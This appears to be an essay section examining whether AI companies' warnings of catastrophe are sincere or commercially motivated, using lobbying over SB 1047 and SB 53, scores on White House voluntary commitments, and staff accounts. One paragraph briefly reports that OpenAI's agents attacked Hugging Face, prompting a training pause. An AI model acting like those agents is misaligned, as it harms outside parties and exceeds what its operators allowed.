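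SB 1047 is the strongest evidence against the view that AI companies warn of catastrophe to win rules that keep out smaller competitors. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared nearly every start-up. Large companies that wanted rules only they could afford should have supported it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, observed that much of the industry fought hard against even this narrow bill. The companies' conduct fits much better with the view that they use warnings and voluntary commitments as a substitute for law. Their leaders talked about danger, signed voluntary commitments and then opposed a binding rule on the same subject. OpenAI's preference for federal law was reasonable in principle, but Congress showed no sign of passing any.

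Anthropic's record is more mixed. In 2024 it requested changes that weakened SB 1047, for example by limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, which is what Yew and Judge would expect. But it then told Governor Newsom that the amended bill was probably worth having. It endorsed SB 53 before the bill was certain to become law, and it opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. A company that only wanted to avoid binding rules would not have taken these last three positions.

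A modified version of the barrier account still applies to Anthropic. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so SB 53 required little new of it. The extra work fell mostly on large rivals with less developed safety programmes. Supporting a rule that burdens competitors more is good business even when the rule exempts every start-up. But a company would also support such a rule if it thought its own precautions were necessary and wanted others to adopt them.

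### What companies did about the risks they named

Another way to judge companies' sincerity is to compare their promises with their conduct. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these into 30 yes-or-no items and scores each company on whether public evidence up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met them. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

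The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A company that believed its model could help a terrorist build a weapon would want to stop anyone stealing those files. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero, so those five must have averaged a little over 50 per cent. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who signed the extinction statement, work for companies in that group. But the chief executives of Inflection and Stability AI had signed it too, and their companies scored zero, so the scores are little help in judging whether the signatories meant it.

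Wang and colleagues stress that the scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. Several companies that scored zero barely develop models, and Meta publishes its weights anyway. A company that treated the commitments as publicity would also have published evidence that it kept them, so a high score doesn't rule out advertising as the motive.

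A company gives up more by interrupting its work than by publishing documents, so a pause is better evidence that it believes its own warnings. Kahn reported that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and kept some of its largest training runs on hold while it added controls. OpenAI had just suffered a public scandal, so fear of lawsuits or new laws might have produced the same pause, though a company that only wanted to appear concerned could have done something less disruptive.

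### What staff and former staff say

In his resignation post, Jacob Coxon warned of extinction by the end of the decade and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Gary Marcus considers the prediction absurd, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he still credited Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, with showing what many people inside those companies think. Coxon's evidence mainly concerns what staff believe, not whether they are right.

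Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported similar fears from more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared executives would choose profit over safety.

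Worried employees are probably the most likely to talk anonymously, but their accounts still count against a cynical version of the advertising theory, in which insiders know the danger is exaggerated. Many staff own shares and would lose money if their company couldn't release its best models. An impressive model too dangerous to sell is good publicity for a while, as GPT-2 was for OpenAI in 2019, but the model eventually has to earn revenue.

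The sources also give some support to the understatement account, because staff describe a larger danger than they think their executives recognise. But executives may see the same tests and be less worried, rather than be hiding what they know. Both companies denied putting profit first. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

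### Where two accounts fit the same conduct

The evidence for sincerity is strongest for staff and some founders, but it only partly weakens the commercial explanations, because a sincere person can also profit. Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Amodei has written about slowing the frontier. Someone who feared losing control of AI would want such limits, but so would a leading company, because limits on everyone make it harder for those behind to catch up. The details of a proposal could help distinguish these motives. A limit on only the strongest models would restrain the leaders and let others close the gap, while requiring a licence to enter the field would hold back newcomers and protect the leaders.

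Voluntary safety plans are just as ambiguous. A developer would write one if it thought the danger was close and legislation was slow, or if it wanted to persuade lawmakers that legislation was unnecessary. A company's response to a bill is more informative. By that measure, Anthropic and OpenAI looked different in 2024 and 2025 but more alike by 2026, when OpenAI was urging congressional offices to pass safety legislation.

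Seymour's and Marx's accounts would need evidence that companies time or shape their warnings to attract money. Internal messages about fundraising could provide it, as Exxon's communications plan did for climate change. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) presents a broader scholarly version of their argument, citing Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff for the view that stories of an AI takeover divert regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power. This claim is about the stories' effects, so proof that every executive was sincere would not refute it.

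A company's warnings would be tested most clearly if it had finished a model it believed to be dangerous and competitors were about to match it. Releasing the model would show that commercial pressure had outweighed the stated fear. If the company instead held it back for months while rivals took its customers, that decision would be very hard to explain as advertising.
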